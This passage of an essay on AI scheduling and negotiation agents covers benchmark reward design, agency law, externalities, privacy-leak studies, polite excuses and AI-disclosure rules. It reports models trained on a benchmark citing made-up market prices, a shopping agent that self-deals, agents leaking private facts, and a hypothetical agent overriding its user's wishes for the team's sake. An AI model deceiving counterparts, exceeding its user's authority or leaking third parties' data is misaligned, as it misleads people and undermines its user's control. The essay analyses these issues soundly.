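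That last change doesn't lower the reward, because no meeting and the worst slot are both worth zero. Suppose the requester offers Ana's worst slot, and her agent can accept it or hold out for the best one. If it holds out, it gets the best slot with probability *q* and no meeting otherwise. Under this reward, it should hold out however small *q* is. But if meeting Chloe at any hour is worth 2 to Ana, on top of the slot's value, accepting is worth 2.2 and holding out is worth 2.9 × *q*, so the agent should hold out only if *q* is above 0.76. An agent trained on the benchmark's reward would also hold out when *q* is lower, and would lose Ana some clients.

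Training also changed the model's tone. In the job negotiation, the share of messages with phrases such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable" rose from 2% to 43%, though the messages stayed about as polite. A polite "non-negotiable" is fine with a car dealer, but saying it to Ben could hurt Ana's relationship with him more than the slot would benefit her. In one haggling game, the model also learned to cite made-up market prices.

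In a side experiment on four of the games, models that were better at predicting the other side's next move got better deals, but being better at guessing what the other side wanted made little difference. An agent that is supposed to yield sensibly needs the second skill at least as much, since it can't take account of a burden on the other side that it hasn't noticed. Training it only on the user's outcome gives it little incentive to develop that skill.

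These scores don't mean much outside their own studies. When buying, GPT-4.1 captured almost none of the available value in Microsoft's original benchmark, but 0.804 of it in the version that Hua and colleagues adapted. The two versions used different opponents and different software around the model, which evidently affect the score a great deal.

### Why the middle slot never wins

Suppose Ana cares about Ben's convenience and wants her agent to take it into account. A simple way is to give his value a weight *w* and add it to hers. If a slot is worth *u* to Ana and 1 − *u* to Ben, the total is

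*u* + *w*(1 − *u*) = *w* + (1 − *w*)*u*

When *w* is below 1, the total rises with *u*, so Ana's favourite slot has the highest total. When *w* is above 1, the total falls as *u* rises, so her least favourite slot has the highest total. When *w* is 1, all the slots tie. The table shows this for the three slots from before.

| Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Total if *w* = 0.5 | Total if *w* = 1 | Total if *w* = 1.5 |
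|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 1 | 1.40 |

An agent that gives Ben half as much weight as Ana books the same slot as one that ignores him. Raising Ben's weight changes nothing until it exceeds Ana's, at which point the agent favors Ben over Ana. A compromise slot is never better than both Ana's preferred slot and Ben's.

This follows from adding values that are exact opposites. A rule that accounts for how evenly people share the value can still favour the middle slot. If the agent maximises the smaller of the two values, the three slots score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, so the middle one is best. It is also best if the agent maximises the product of the two values. But outcome optimality includes no such rule, so an agent that compromises on purpose gets the same 0.43 as one that tried to hold out and gave in.

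SocialRL uses fair deals as reference points in three of its other domains. In the games about dividing items, for instance, the reference is the best result a player can get from an efficient split in which neither side would rather have the other's share. The reference only changes how quickly the reward grows, so the model gains less from each further step past its fair share but never loses reward by taking more. If the fair result is worth 0.5 to the player, improving the player's result from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.27 to the reward, and improving it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds another 0.18.

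Outcome optimality also doesn't measure how much is at stake. If Ana's three slots were worth 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, she would hardly mind which one she got, yet the worst would still score 0. Microsoft's *Generating data*, part of the benchmark's documentation, describes the preferences as leanings towards mornings or afternoons. Many people would readily give up a morning slot if a colleague had a good reason to ask.

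The documentation also shows that the benchmark includes requesters with different relationships to the employee, although its scores don't account for them. Each invented employee receives seven requests: from a stranger, a known vendor, a client, the employee's manager, a colleague in the same department, a colleague in another department and a direct report. The default settings use 20 employees, which makes 140 requests. Researchers could report the results separately for each kind of requester. An average alone could hide a difference that Dev would certainly notice, because an agent that gives in to every manager and wins against every direct report could score the same as one that treats them alike.

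Microsoft's researchers acknowledge the gap. They write that an agent should base how hard it pushes on the user's relationship with the other person, and that "sometimes the right outcome is reached through compromise". Their example is a senior executive, whom a pushy agent might offend. That is sensible advice for dealing with Ben, but agents trained on a measure built only from such examples would learn to yield to powerful people. Ana has at least as much reason to go easy on Dev, who can't easily push back.

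### What a better measure would need

Real preferences are rarely exact opposites. Ana may mildly prefer ten o'clock, while Ben has to take a child to the dentist then. In the next table, noon is worth as much to Ana as the middle slot was before, but it suits Ben almost as well as his favourite time.

| Slot | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Total if *w* = 0.2 | Total if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
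| Ten o'clock | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Noon | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 1.3 |
| Four o'clock | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 1.1 |

Which time has the highest total now depends on the weight *w*, and it is noon whenever *w* is between 0.57 and 3. Ana might set *w* at 0.2 for a stranger with something to sell, in which case her agent should hold out for ten. She might set it at 1 for Ben, and then the agent should agree to noon.

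A researcher could score the agent on the total instead of on Ana's value, with the same rescaling from worst to best. With *w* at 1, noon would score 1, four o'clock 0.33 and ten o'clock 0. An agent that secured ten o'clock, Ana's favourite slot, would come last despite an outcome optimality of 1. The test would still measure whether the agent serves Ana, provided the weight is hers. The power score in the politeness formula can't serve as that weight because it only guides wording.

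A weight also can't represent a promise like the one to Dev, so the measure would have to treat some commitments as limits the agent may not cross without asking Ana.

Repeated dealings give even a selfish user a reason to yield. Insisting on ten o'clock gains Ana 0.4 compared with noon. Suppose that next week she will need a favour from Ben worth 0.6 to her, and that with probability *p* he will refuse it because her agent insisted this week. Insisting is then worthwhile only if 0.4 > 0.6 × *p*, which means *p* must be below about 0.67. If Ben is more likely than that to refuse, Ana should give way this week even if she doesn't care about him.

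SocialReasoning-Bench treats each meeting as a separate encounter, so an agent that insists on its user's interest faces no later consequences. To include those consequences, researchers would need to have the same pairs of agents meet many times, let each agent remember how the other behaved, and score the whole series. They would also need to record who gave way last time and how much they gave up, so that an agent could yield when its turn came.

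The effects can spread beyond two people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, notes that a model dealing with so many people is in "an unusually repeated game". The remark is about honesty, but it also applies to bargaining. If one widely used calendar agent haggles over every slot, Ben will learn to expect it from everyone who uses that agent, including users who would happily have taken noon.

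Finally, the measure would have to include people outside the conversation. In Microsoft's test, the agents can score only by choosing a slot that is free in both calendars, so they can never improve their result by moving someone else's meeting. Ana's problem on Thursday involves just such a move. A test that included these moves would count each one as a burden on Dev, and the third as a larger burden than the first.

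In a simulation, the researchers would know all these numbers. In practice, Ana's agent would have to ask Ben how inconvenient ten o'clock is for him, and Ben's agent would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Loyalty and care in the law

*Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law on what representatives owe the people they represent, lists the main duties. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) paraphrases them: an agent must be loyal, stay within its authority, keep confidences, and deal candidly and diligently. Microsoft borrows from this legal tradition when it presents outcome optimality and due diligence together as a measure of an agent's duty of care.

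*Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes the duty of loyalty as a response to the worry that agents will exploit their position for themselves, rather than as a duty to win. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a human agent with a budget of $10,000 for 100 widgets, who buys them for $9,000, bills the full $10,000 and keeps the difference. In their AI version, a shopping agent finds an item at $450 and at $425 and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer.

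The models in Microsoft's test failed in another way, by making concessions that benefited the other party and gained them nothing. A rule against self-dealing would therefore not have helped much, and the duty of care is a better fit. *Governing AI Agents* similarly notes that there is only limited, though growing, evidence of AI agents pursuing their own interests. *Loyal Agents* (2026) uses "loyalty" more narrowly still, to mean an agent's control over what it reveals.

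In law, an agent's duty of care depends on the situation. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes the standard as the care, competence and diligence "normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances". A good human assistant who is buying a car for Ana opens low and concedes slowly. When asked to find an hour with her manager, Ben, the same assistant would probably offer two or three times and let him choose. Microsoft's reference program for scheduling uses the same approach with a stranger as with the user's manager, so an agent that treats Ben as a good assistant would can score lower on diligence.

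An agent's loyalty to Ana could leave nobody looking out for Dev. If the agent must act only for Ana's benefit, it seems to have no reason to spare Dev a third postponement.

*Implied authority* provides part of a reply. Nobody can spell out every instruction, so the law lets an agent do what it "reasonably understands" the task to require. In Riedl and Desai's example, someone who asks an agent to send a document overnight, without naming a courier, leaves that choice to the agent. The same idea also limits what an agent may do. Ana asked for an hour with Ben and Chloe, but an agent that has read "Thursday, I promise" can't reasonably understand her to want the promise broken, so keeping it to Dev is part of being loyal to Ana.

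This protects Dev only as far as Ana cares about Dev. If she doesn't, agency law adds little protection. Riedl and Desai stress that a user's authority never overrides the law, but moving a meeting is legal. They also criticise computer scientists for neglecting third parties, whom agency law does consider. However, its rules for third parties mostly concern information, such as whether they know whom the agent represents. Under such a rule, Dev might learn that Ana's software had sent the message, but would still lose the hour.

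### Costs to people who never agreed

Economists call a cost that falls on an outsider an *externality*. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use the idea to distinguish two goals that people often treat as one. An AI system has *direct alignment* if it pursues the goals of the person operating it, regardless of the effects on anyone else. It has *social alignment* if it pursues the goals of a wider group and takes into account everyone it affects. An agent that gets Ana her meeting by moving Dev without asking could be directly aligned but not socially aligned.

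Doing what the user meant and treating other people decently often go together, and much of what an agent needs for one it also needs for the other. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a man getting ready for a party tells his phone to "call Jon", and it wakes his boss at eleven at night instead of calling his brother, who is listed as "Jonathan". They present this as a failure to understand the user, but the boss also lost sleep.

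When the goals conflict, Korinek and Balwit's definition of an externality is useful. They apply the term when a system affects people without their agreement and without compensation from whoever benefits. If Dev agrees to Friday, or gets a longer meeting in return, the effect on Dev is no longer an externality in this sense. Ana's agent can therefore ask Dev, or offer Dev something, without having to decide whose time matters more.

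They think some externalities are acceptable. When one company improves its product, its rivals lose customers, and society accepts this as fair competition. An office may similarly accept that client calls take priority over internal meetings. The agent has to know which externalities the group tolerates.

Economists sometimes represent what a group wants with a *social welfare function*, which combines everyone's interests into one score. A utilitarian function adds them up, as the weighted totals above did with *w* at 1, while a Rawlsian one counts only the interests of whoever is worst off. The two can give different answers, and there is no general way to derive a complete ranking from people's individual preferences. Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority votes can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who acts on a mistaken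 idea of what society wants, with nobody able to correct them, becomes a dictator. An agent that kept Dev's slot against Ana's wishes, because it had concluded that this was best for the team, would be a small example.

They reply by giving up on a complete ranking and following only the part people agree on. Suppose the agent could ask Dev to move a meeting, move it without asking, or leave it alone and schedule Chloe for next week. Ana's colleagues might all agree that asking Dev is better than moving the meeting without asking, but disagree about whether to ask Dev or make Chloe wait. The agent should then rule out moving it without asking, and leave the other choice to Ana.

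This modest standard doesn't cover the case Ana finds hardest, when Dev would say yes but resent it. Korinek and Balwit accept that people don't share all their preferences, and they see settling the resulting conflicts as a task for governance. They also point out that small groups agree more easily than large ones. A whole society could hardly agree on detailed rules for moving meetings, but a team of eight could decide that nobody moves the same person's meeting twice in a row without talking to them first, and everyone's agent could follow that rule.

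### Holding the user to account

In *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships*, the philosophers Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent should respond when its own user treats people badly. They compare this to friendship, where we may feel that we should step in if a friend is abusive to a waiter, even though we aren't the ones who suffer. They argue that an assistant that helps however its user behaves can make it easier to harm third parties and get people used to relationships without limits.

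They propose three responses. *Distancing* means giving a cooler or more basic kind of help, *disengaging* means refusing a request, and *discouraging* means offering feedback or prompting the user to think again. The agent should respond in proportion to the offence and normally start with the milder responses. Their argument is moral, and they say researchers still need to find out when such responses work.

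Disengaging would be absurd in Ana's case, because postponing a one-to-one is at worst a minor discourtesy. It may not even be that, since she and Dev may have already agreed in person to meet on Friday. Distancing would be worse, because a user who gets half-hearted help without being told why can't correct the misunderstanding. That leaves mild discouragement, such as "This would be the third move, and you promised Dev this Thursday. Shall I ask about Friday?"

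Many users would find even this irritating if it came with a lecture. Anthropic's constitution counts moralising as disrespectful, and Askell and Carlsmith list unrequested ethical advice among the habits that make a model annoying and less useful. It is also unclear whose standards the agent would apply. Lange and colleagues deliberately leave the norms open because they vary between cultures and settings, but an agent can't hold Ana to account without choosing some. If her employer supplies the agent, the employer might choose them.

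Keeping the message proportionate partly addresses this. The message above contains two facts and a question, with no judgment of Ana's character. The agent is holding her to a promise she made herself, so it doesn't need to bring in an outside norm. If she replies that she has already spoken to Dev, the agent can go ahead. Such reminders also have to be rare, or they will cause approval fatigue.

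Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) also takes a position between pure loyalty and social alignment. It says Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, "but without representing their interests". This is easy to follow with the car dealer but less clear with Dev, because reminding Ana of the two earlier moves could count as either consideration or speaking up for Dev. Ana would probably want the reminder either way, since she has to face Dev on Friday.

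## What the agent tells other people and what it keeps back

Only Ana reads the reminders her agent sends her, but most of what the agent writes goes to other people. Suppose that a few weeks later a hospital gives Ana an appointment on Thursday at three. Ben wants that hour for a budget review, Chloe has suggested a call then, and Ana normally meets Dev at that time. The agent has to turn all three down and decide how much to tell them about the reason.

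The agent can't treat every medical fact as secret, because Ana may want some people to know. Under *contextual integrity*, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, each act of sharing a fact is proper if it fits the norms of the setting the fact came from. The theory describes each act of sharing by five parameters.

| Parameter | The hospital writes to Ana | Her agent writes to Dev |
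|---|---|---|
| Sender | The hospital | Ana's agent |
| Recipient | Ana | Dev |
| Subject (whom the information is about) | Ana | Ana |
| Type of information | Time and clinic | Time and clinic |
| Condition of transmission | Medical confidentiality | Nothing agreed |

The condition of transmission is the understanding on which someone shares the information, such as in confidence or with the subject's consent. An agent that considered only the subject and the type of information would treat these two messages alike. A change in the last row can make the second message appropriate. For example, if Dev has offered Ana a lift and she has accepted, the agent can send Dev the name of the clinic.

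### One appointment, three recipients

The agent can say that Ana is unavailable, give a vague reason such as "a personal appointment", or mention the hospital.

The first of these is enough for Chloe if the agent also offers another time. If the agent says only that Ana is unavailable, Chloe might think Ana has more important clients. "Ana can't do Thursday. Would Friday at three suit you?" avoids this without giving a reason.

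Ben may need to know more. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same example: an employee's medical appointment may be fine to share with the personnel department, but not with a colleague who asks whether the employee is free. Ben is Ana's manager, so he falls between those two cases. If this is a single visit, he can tell from "a personal appointment" that the hour can't move. If Ana will be away every Thursday for two months, he has to plan around her absences, and leaving them unexplained could harm her more than a short explanation would. She should probably give that explanation herself.

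Telling Dev only that Ana is "unavailable" reveals the least but would strain their relationship the most, because after two postponements for clients, Dev will probably assume this is a third. Saying she has "a personal appointment she can't move" corrects that impression and reveals little. The true reason would be more convincing and might show trust, but Dev would then have to keep it private and might worry. A vague reason can also prompt a kind question ("Nothing serious, I hope?"), which the agent should leave for Ana to answer.

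Ana can always add a reason later, but she can't take one back once the agent has shared it. A sensible default is therefore for the agent to reveal only what the other person needs in order to adjust, and to ask Ana before sharing more. CalBench's privacy measure ignores why a slot is taken, so it can't reflect this choice.

*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes what can happen without such a default. Borges built a personal agent called Liv and let it take part in friends' group chats for two months. When a friend proposed lunch on a Friday, Liv replied that the day looked open apart from a family call at 11pm, though nobody had asked about the evening. Liv's silence caused trouble too. One friend was hurt that it hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby. These are one builder's observations of his own friends, backed by twelve interviews, so they show what can go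 wrong but not how often.

### How often agents reveal too much

Wang and Jiang (2026) built AgentSocialBench, a set of more than 300 invented scenarios in seven categories, to measure such leaks. Each fact in a user's profile has a sensitivity score from 1 to 5, and each scenario lists the facts that the agents must protect. Another language model reads the conversation and marks each private fact as not leaked, partly leaked (hinted at or easy to infer) or fully leaked. The leakage rate is roughly the share of private facts that leaked partly or fully, although the exact calculation differs between categories.

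These are the rates for six of the categories, across eight models that had no privacy instructions.

| Situation | Example | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| One user's agents share work across parts of the user's life | A health agent briefs a social agent about a hike | 40–67% |
| An agent talks to another person | Planning a dinner without revealing the user's budget | 21–30% |
| Two users' agents talk | Arranging joint workouts when one user has a heart condition | 14–29% |
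| Group chat | Planning a family party after one member has lost a job | 16–30% |
| One agent collects answers from several people | Gathering salary expectations | 6–20% |
| Agents compete | Two candidates' agents seek the same job | 8–10% |

In the seventh category, the rules required agents to tell close family more than acquaintances, and the agents complied almost perfectly. So the models could adapt to a relationship when the scenario spelled out who was allowed to know what, but Ana's agent would usually have to work that out itself.

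An agent evidently doesn't have to leak a lot to complete tasks. In Wang and Jiang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 94% of tasks and leaked no more than the average model in any row of the table. Kimi K2.5 completed 93% and had the highest leakage in the first four rows. These results only weakly support Wang and Jiang's conclusion that more capable models finish more tasks but also leak more.

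The researchers then gave the agents privacy rules and approved phrases for sensitive topics. In the two-party categories, average leakage fell only from 36% to 32%. Full leaks dropped sharply, but partial leaks increased. In conversations with other people or their agents, total leakage rose. Wang and Jiang call this the *abstraction paradox*. An agent that would have said nothing about a user's diet now mentioned it using the approved phrase.

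Part of the paradox may come from the scoring. In one scenario, Sarah is having chemotherapy and her friends are planning a hike. The approved phrases include "health considerations that limit activity intensity", yet the scoring guide counts "She has medical reasons for needing lighter activity" as a partial leak, though the two mean nearly the same thing. Wang and Jiang point out that the judge didn't know which instructions an agent had received. That rules out one kind of bias, but it doesn't settle whether an approved phrase should count against the agent. The guide's example of no leak, "She prefers shorter, shaded trails lately", is better than either phrase because it gives Sarah's friends what they need to choose a route without mentioning her health.

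PiSAs tests assistants shared by a whole organisation. Its 265 scenarios cover decisions such as assigning work, scheduling events and discharging hospital patients. Gupta and colleagues labelled every fact by whether the decision requires it and by which users may see it. A system can therefore fail by passing on a fact the decision doesn't require or by revealing any fact to a user who may not see it, but every task can be solved without doing either.

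The study tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in three designs. In one, a single agent sees everything. In the other two, each user has an agent that sees only that user's data, and the agents communicate through a coordinator in one design and directly in the other. Every agent had strong instructions to protect privacy.

| Design | Inappropriate facts passed on (average) | Facts that reached the wrong user | Necessary facts gathered |
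|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 37% | 100%, by definition | 91–99% |
| Separate agents with a coordinator | 26% | 11–25% | 55–87% |
| Separate agents in direct contact | 19% | 10–34% | 45–69% |

Separating the data reduced violations, but largely because the agents shared less of everything, including facts the decision depended on. Even GPT-6 Astra, which did well on privacy, made the right decision in 76% of runs as a single agent but in 42% as a team of agents in direct contact.

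Giving the separate agents a memory mostly moved the privacy violations from their messages into that memory. With GPT-5.6 Sol under the strongest privacy instructions, private and shared memory together cut inappropriate facts in messages from 9.9% to 6.4%, but the agents also sent fewer messages because they could look things up. Depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy, the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user rose from 15–28% without memory to 36–50% with it. This increase came mostly from agents saving the facts where others could read them, so checking only the messages would have wrongly suggested that privacy had improved.

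When GPT-5.6 Sol worked as a single agent, it passed on 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to something relevant. In Gupta and colleagues' example of an attached detail, the relevant fact is that an employee is busy from ten to eleven, and the private detail is that the reason is a medical appointment. So Ana's agent is unlikely to mention the hospital when it books a restaurant, but much more likely to mention it when explaining why Thursday won't work.

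These percentages overstate what a recipient would read in a single message. The researchers measured inappropriate facts in the information an agent collected before deciding and in messages between agents, not in the final output. They also ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it appeared in any run. A fact that leaks in 10% of runs would therefore count as leaked 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27). The labels are also debatable. Human reviewers agreed with 86.5% of the labels for what was appropriate and 80.6% of those for who could see it.

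Filtering what the model passes on works better than asking it to be discreet, but it also loses some necessary facts. With a single agent, a filter called PrivacyChecker cut the share of inappropriate facts from about 25% to 6%, while the share of necessary facts the agent gathered fell from 97% to 78%. A filter for calendars could be simpler, because ordinary software can pass on the time of an entry and hide its title. The filter would also need to pass on that Ana can't move the appointment, or the agent might offer Ben that time.

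### Polite excuses

Withholding a reason is different from inventing one. Suppose Ben invites Ana to a quiz night on Friday, but she would rather stay at home. Many people would say they had other plans. Can her agent say that for her?

The case for allowing the excuse is that it is kind and conventional. It spares Ben's feelings, which is much of what Brown and Levinson mean by protecting someone's face, and he may not take it literally. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) discusses the standard that users should be able to recognise an assistant's actions as ones they would or could have taken themselves. If Ana makes such excuses all the time, this one meets that standard, and an agent that insisted on telling Ben the truth would represent her badly.

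But that standard protects Ana from surprises without protecting Ben, who may act on what he hears. If he believes that Ana is busy on Friday, he might move the quiz to Saturday for her sake. She then needs a second excuse, and she has to know about the first. A person who makes up an excuse usually remembers it, but Ana may never have read the one her agent sent. The agent also has to keep its story consistent with what it tells Chloe and Dev, and with a calendar that some of them can see.

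False excuses also make true ones less believable. Suppose 5 in every 100 refusals have a genuine medical reason, and agents add an invented one to another 10. Only a third of the medical reasons people hear would then be true. When Ana really has to go to hospital, Dev has good grounds to doubt it. People tell white lies too, but an agent can tell them effortlessly in every awkward case, and millions of users may share the same agent.

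Anthropic's constitution rules out even white lies told to spare someone's feelings, as well as true statements chosen to create a false impression. Claude may still keep a reason to itself. The rule covers what Claude sincerely asserts, so persuasive writing for a user doesn't count as lying. This leaves some room for Claude to help Ana word an excuse that she herself sends, but Claude itself can't tell Ben that she has other plans when she doesn't.

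An agent rarely needs to lie. "Ana won't be there on Friday, but thank you for inviting her" is true and reasonably warm. The more usual "Ana can't make it" is slightly false if she could come and doesn't want to, though few people would feel deceived by it. The case is harder if Ben asks directly whether she is busy. The agent can say that it will leave the question to Ana, but Ben will probably guess the answer, so honesty sometimes leaves Ana worse off than a lie would have.

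### Saying that the sender is an AI

Ben will also read a message differently depending on who he thinks wrote it. Borges and Gill found that when Liv posted in a group, the others couldn't tell whether Liv's owner had asked for that message, given a general instruction earlier, or known nothing about it. If Dev gets a cold message about Thursday, it matters whether Ana chose those words. If he knows an AI sent it, he can also check a surprising claim with Ana or ask to deal with her directly.

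The main objection to a label is that recipients may think Ana couldn't be bothered to write. One Calendar.help user similarly worried that having an assistant made him look superior to his peers. People may also stop noticing the label if every message carries one. These are reasons to keep the label short, and perhaps for Ana to write some messages herself, but they don't justify letting Dev believe that she wrote something she has never seen.

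Developers have taken some steps towards having agents disclose that they are AIs. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, though this rule doesn't require Claude to say so without being asked. Google's Gemini identified itself at the start of its call to the car dealership.

European law now goes further. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026), the package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed only certain duties under the article. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* specifies that companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The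 duty to disclose the AI had no such grace period, and both duties now apply to old and new systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design the agent so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction, unless that is obvious. This duty applies even when Ana uses the agent for a private dinner, because the Act's exemption for personal use covers only users' obligations.

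The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover agents that make bookings, handle correspondence or negotiate. Such an agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for. A label at the top of an email is enough, but a vague word such as "assistant" or a notice in the terms and conditions is not. One clear notice before the first exchange is usually enough, although the agent must also answer truthfully if somebody asks what it is.

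The duty to name the user has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose the AI. According to the guidelines, Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI. The guidelines are also non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

If Ana reviews a draft properly and sends it herself, the duty doesn't apply, because she is the one talking to Dev. Under the guidelines, the mere possibility of human review is not enough. It's unclear whether the duty applies when a user approves a draft without reading to the end, as the organiser did with a long DoubleAgents email. It's also unclear whether it covers Outlook's automatic rescheduling, which tells Dev about a new time as if Ana had changed it. The duty requires a genuine two-way exchange, but the guidelines include AI actions that prompt a human response, and Dev can respond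 by declining.

None of this clearly protects the people in Ana's story. She works in London and Chloe works in Chicago, and the Act covers systems that are sold in the EU or whose output is used there. If Ana's agent is also sold in the EU, its provider may well use the same label everywhere. If it were sold only in Britain, EU law would not require the label unless the agent's messages went to people in the EU.

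### How recipients react

Labelling a message as partly AI-written changes what people think of the sender, but the effect depends on the message. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, ran two studies with 399 people in total. In the first, participants imagined that they and a friend, John, had worked on a neighbourhood event that went badly. John then sent a message that either apologised or blamed them. Half the participants also saw a note that AI had helped write parts of it. ChatGPT had in fact written all the messages, so any difference came from the label, not the quality of the writing.

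The 119 participants whose answers counted in the first study rated how likely a warm person, and then a cold person, would be to communicate as John did. Khadpe and colleagues combined the two ratings into a score:

score = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating)

Ratings of 8 and 2 give a score of 0.8, so the message is strong evidence that John is warm. Ratings of 6 and 4 give 0.6, which is weaker evidence, and a score of 0.5 is no evidence either way. The label moved the scores for both kinds of message towards 0.5, so an apology became weaker evidence of warmth and blame became weaker evidence of coldness.

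The second study added thanks and boasts and asked directly how warm the sender seemed. The AI label made senders of thanks and apologies seem less warm, but not senders of boasts and blame. So people seem to learn less about the sender from a message that AI helped to write, rather than dislike AI help in general. This hurts the sender only when the message would have made a good impression.

Khadpe and colleagues report that earlier experiments fit this pattern. In a 2022 study by Liu and colleagues, for instance, people who sent invitations or condolences seemed less warm when they appeared to have used AI. Khadpe and colleagues did not test refusals, but their explanation suggests that a label would make a kind refusal seem less kind and a curt one less curt.

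*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) includes reader comments that show why people think less of an apology when they learn AI helped write it. It counted 71 responses about a loss of human touch or sincerity and 82 about AI being wrong for the occasion. One reader said of an apology written with even a little AI help, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere."

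People can also take AI help as a compliment. In the interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), a few participants thought that using AI in personal communication was insincere, but most saw it as a sign of effort. One was moved to learn that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. All the participants had used AI for this themselves, which may have made them more forgiving, and the mother had also put in some work herself. If Ana's agent notices a clash, writes to Dev and only tells her afterwards, Ana has made no effort, so the favourable findings probably don't apply.

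This suggests that Ana should divide up the work. Her agent can ask Chloe about Friday in a message labeled as AI-written, since Chloe would learn little about Ana's character from a message about times. Ana would do better to write the apology to Dev herself. The EU's rules would let her send the agent's draft under her own name if she had reviewed it properly, but Dev might still wonder whether she wrote it. All the experiments described here used imagined senders or single texts. None of the participants had worked with the sender for years, whereas Dev can judge Ana on much more than one email.

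### People who never chose the assistant

An agent can send an honest, clearly labelled message and still know more about Dev than Dev would like. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of this kind of problem, in which an assistant built around one user came to involve other people and this created a risk. From 4,086 search results and some further searching, the review identified 58 studies describing 118 risks. The studies provided evidence for 94 of these risks and only arguments for the other 24.

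Some of the people at risk had chosen to share an assistant. Others, like Dev, only received its messages, or appeared in a user's emails or within range of a microphone. Chen and colleagues found several kinds of harm to them:

- An agent with access to someone's messages, calendar and documents can combine scattered traces into sensitive conclusions about that person's friends and colleagues.
- Agents that gather information for their users can burden colleagues with questions.
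- Meeting assistants and wearable devices can record people who never agreed to it.
- In one study, somebody impersonating an agent's owner got it to spread false claims about another person.

The first of these could easily happen to Dev. Ana's mailbox might contain messages in which Dev cancels a lunch, asks to start late on Mondays and mentions sleeping badly. Dev told Ana each of these things for a reason. If her agent puts them together and suggests that Dev may be ill, it has created new information about Dev that he never told anyone. Under contextual integrity, Dev is the subject of that information, so Ana's permission alone doesn't make it proper for the agent to pass it to Ben. Giving Dev's interests more weight when choosing a meeting time wouldn't fix this either.

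Borges and Gill make a related point about consent. Liv's owner had asked the group whether Liv could join, and the friend with the baby had agreed. But she may not have understood that Liv's memory might keep her messages and her son's photo on a server that one member of the group controlled. Similarly, Dev may be happy to get scheduling emails from Ana's agent without realising that it keeps and rereads his replies.

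Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of the 118 risks (27%). They had only proposed one for another 70, and Chen and colleagues found none for the remaining 16. Most of the tested ways to give affected people more control limited what cameras and microphones capture, for instance by filtering out the voices of people nearby. Such filters don't help someone whose words are already in Ana's inbox.

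The counts don't show how common or serious these harms are. Chen and colleagues included only studies that described a risk, one study could contribute up to eight risks, and 30 of the 58 studies were preprints. They also didn't compare the risks with the benefits. Dev, for example, may well prefer a timely message from an agent to a late one from Ana.

Some protections for Dev would be simple to build. Ana's agent could use Dev's replies only to arrange the meeting, and each message could offer Dev a way to reach Ana instead. Chen and colleagues list opt-outs for bystanders among measures that researchers have proposed but not tested. Even a tested opt-out might not help Dev much, since Dev could worry that refusing to deal with a manager's agent would look bad.
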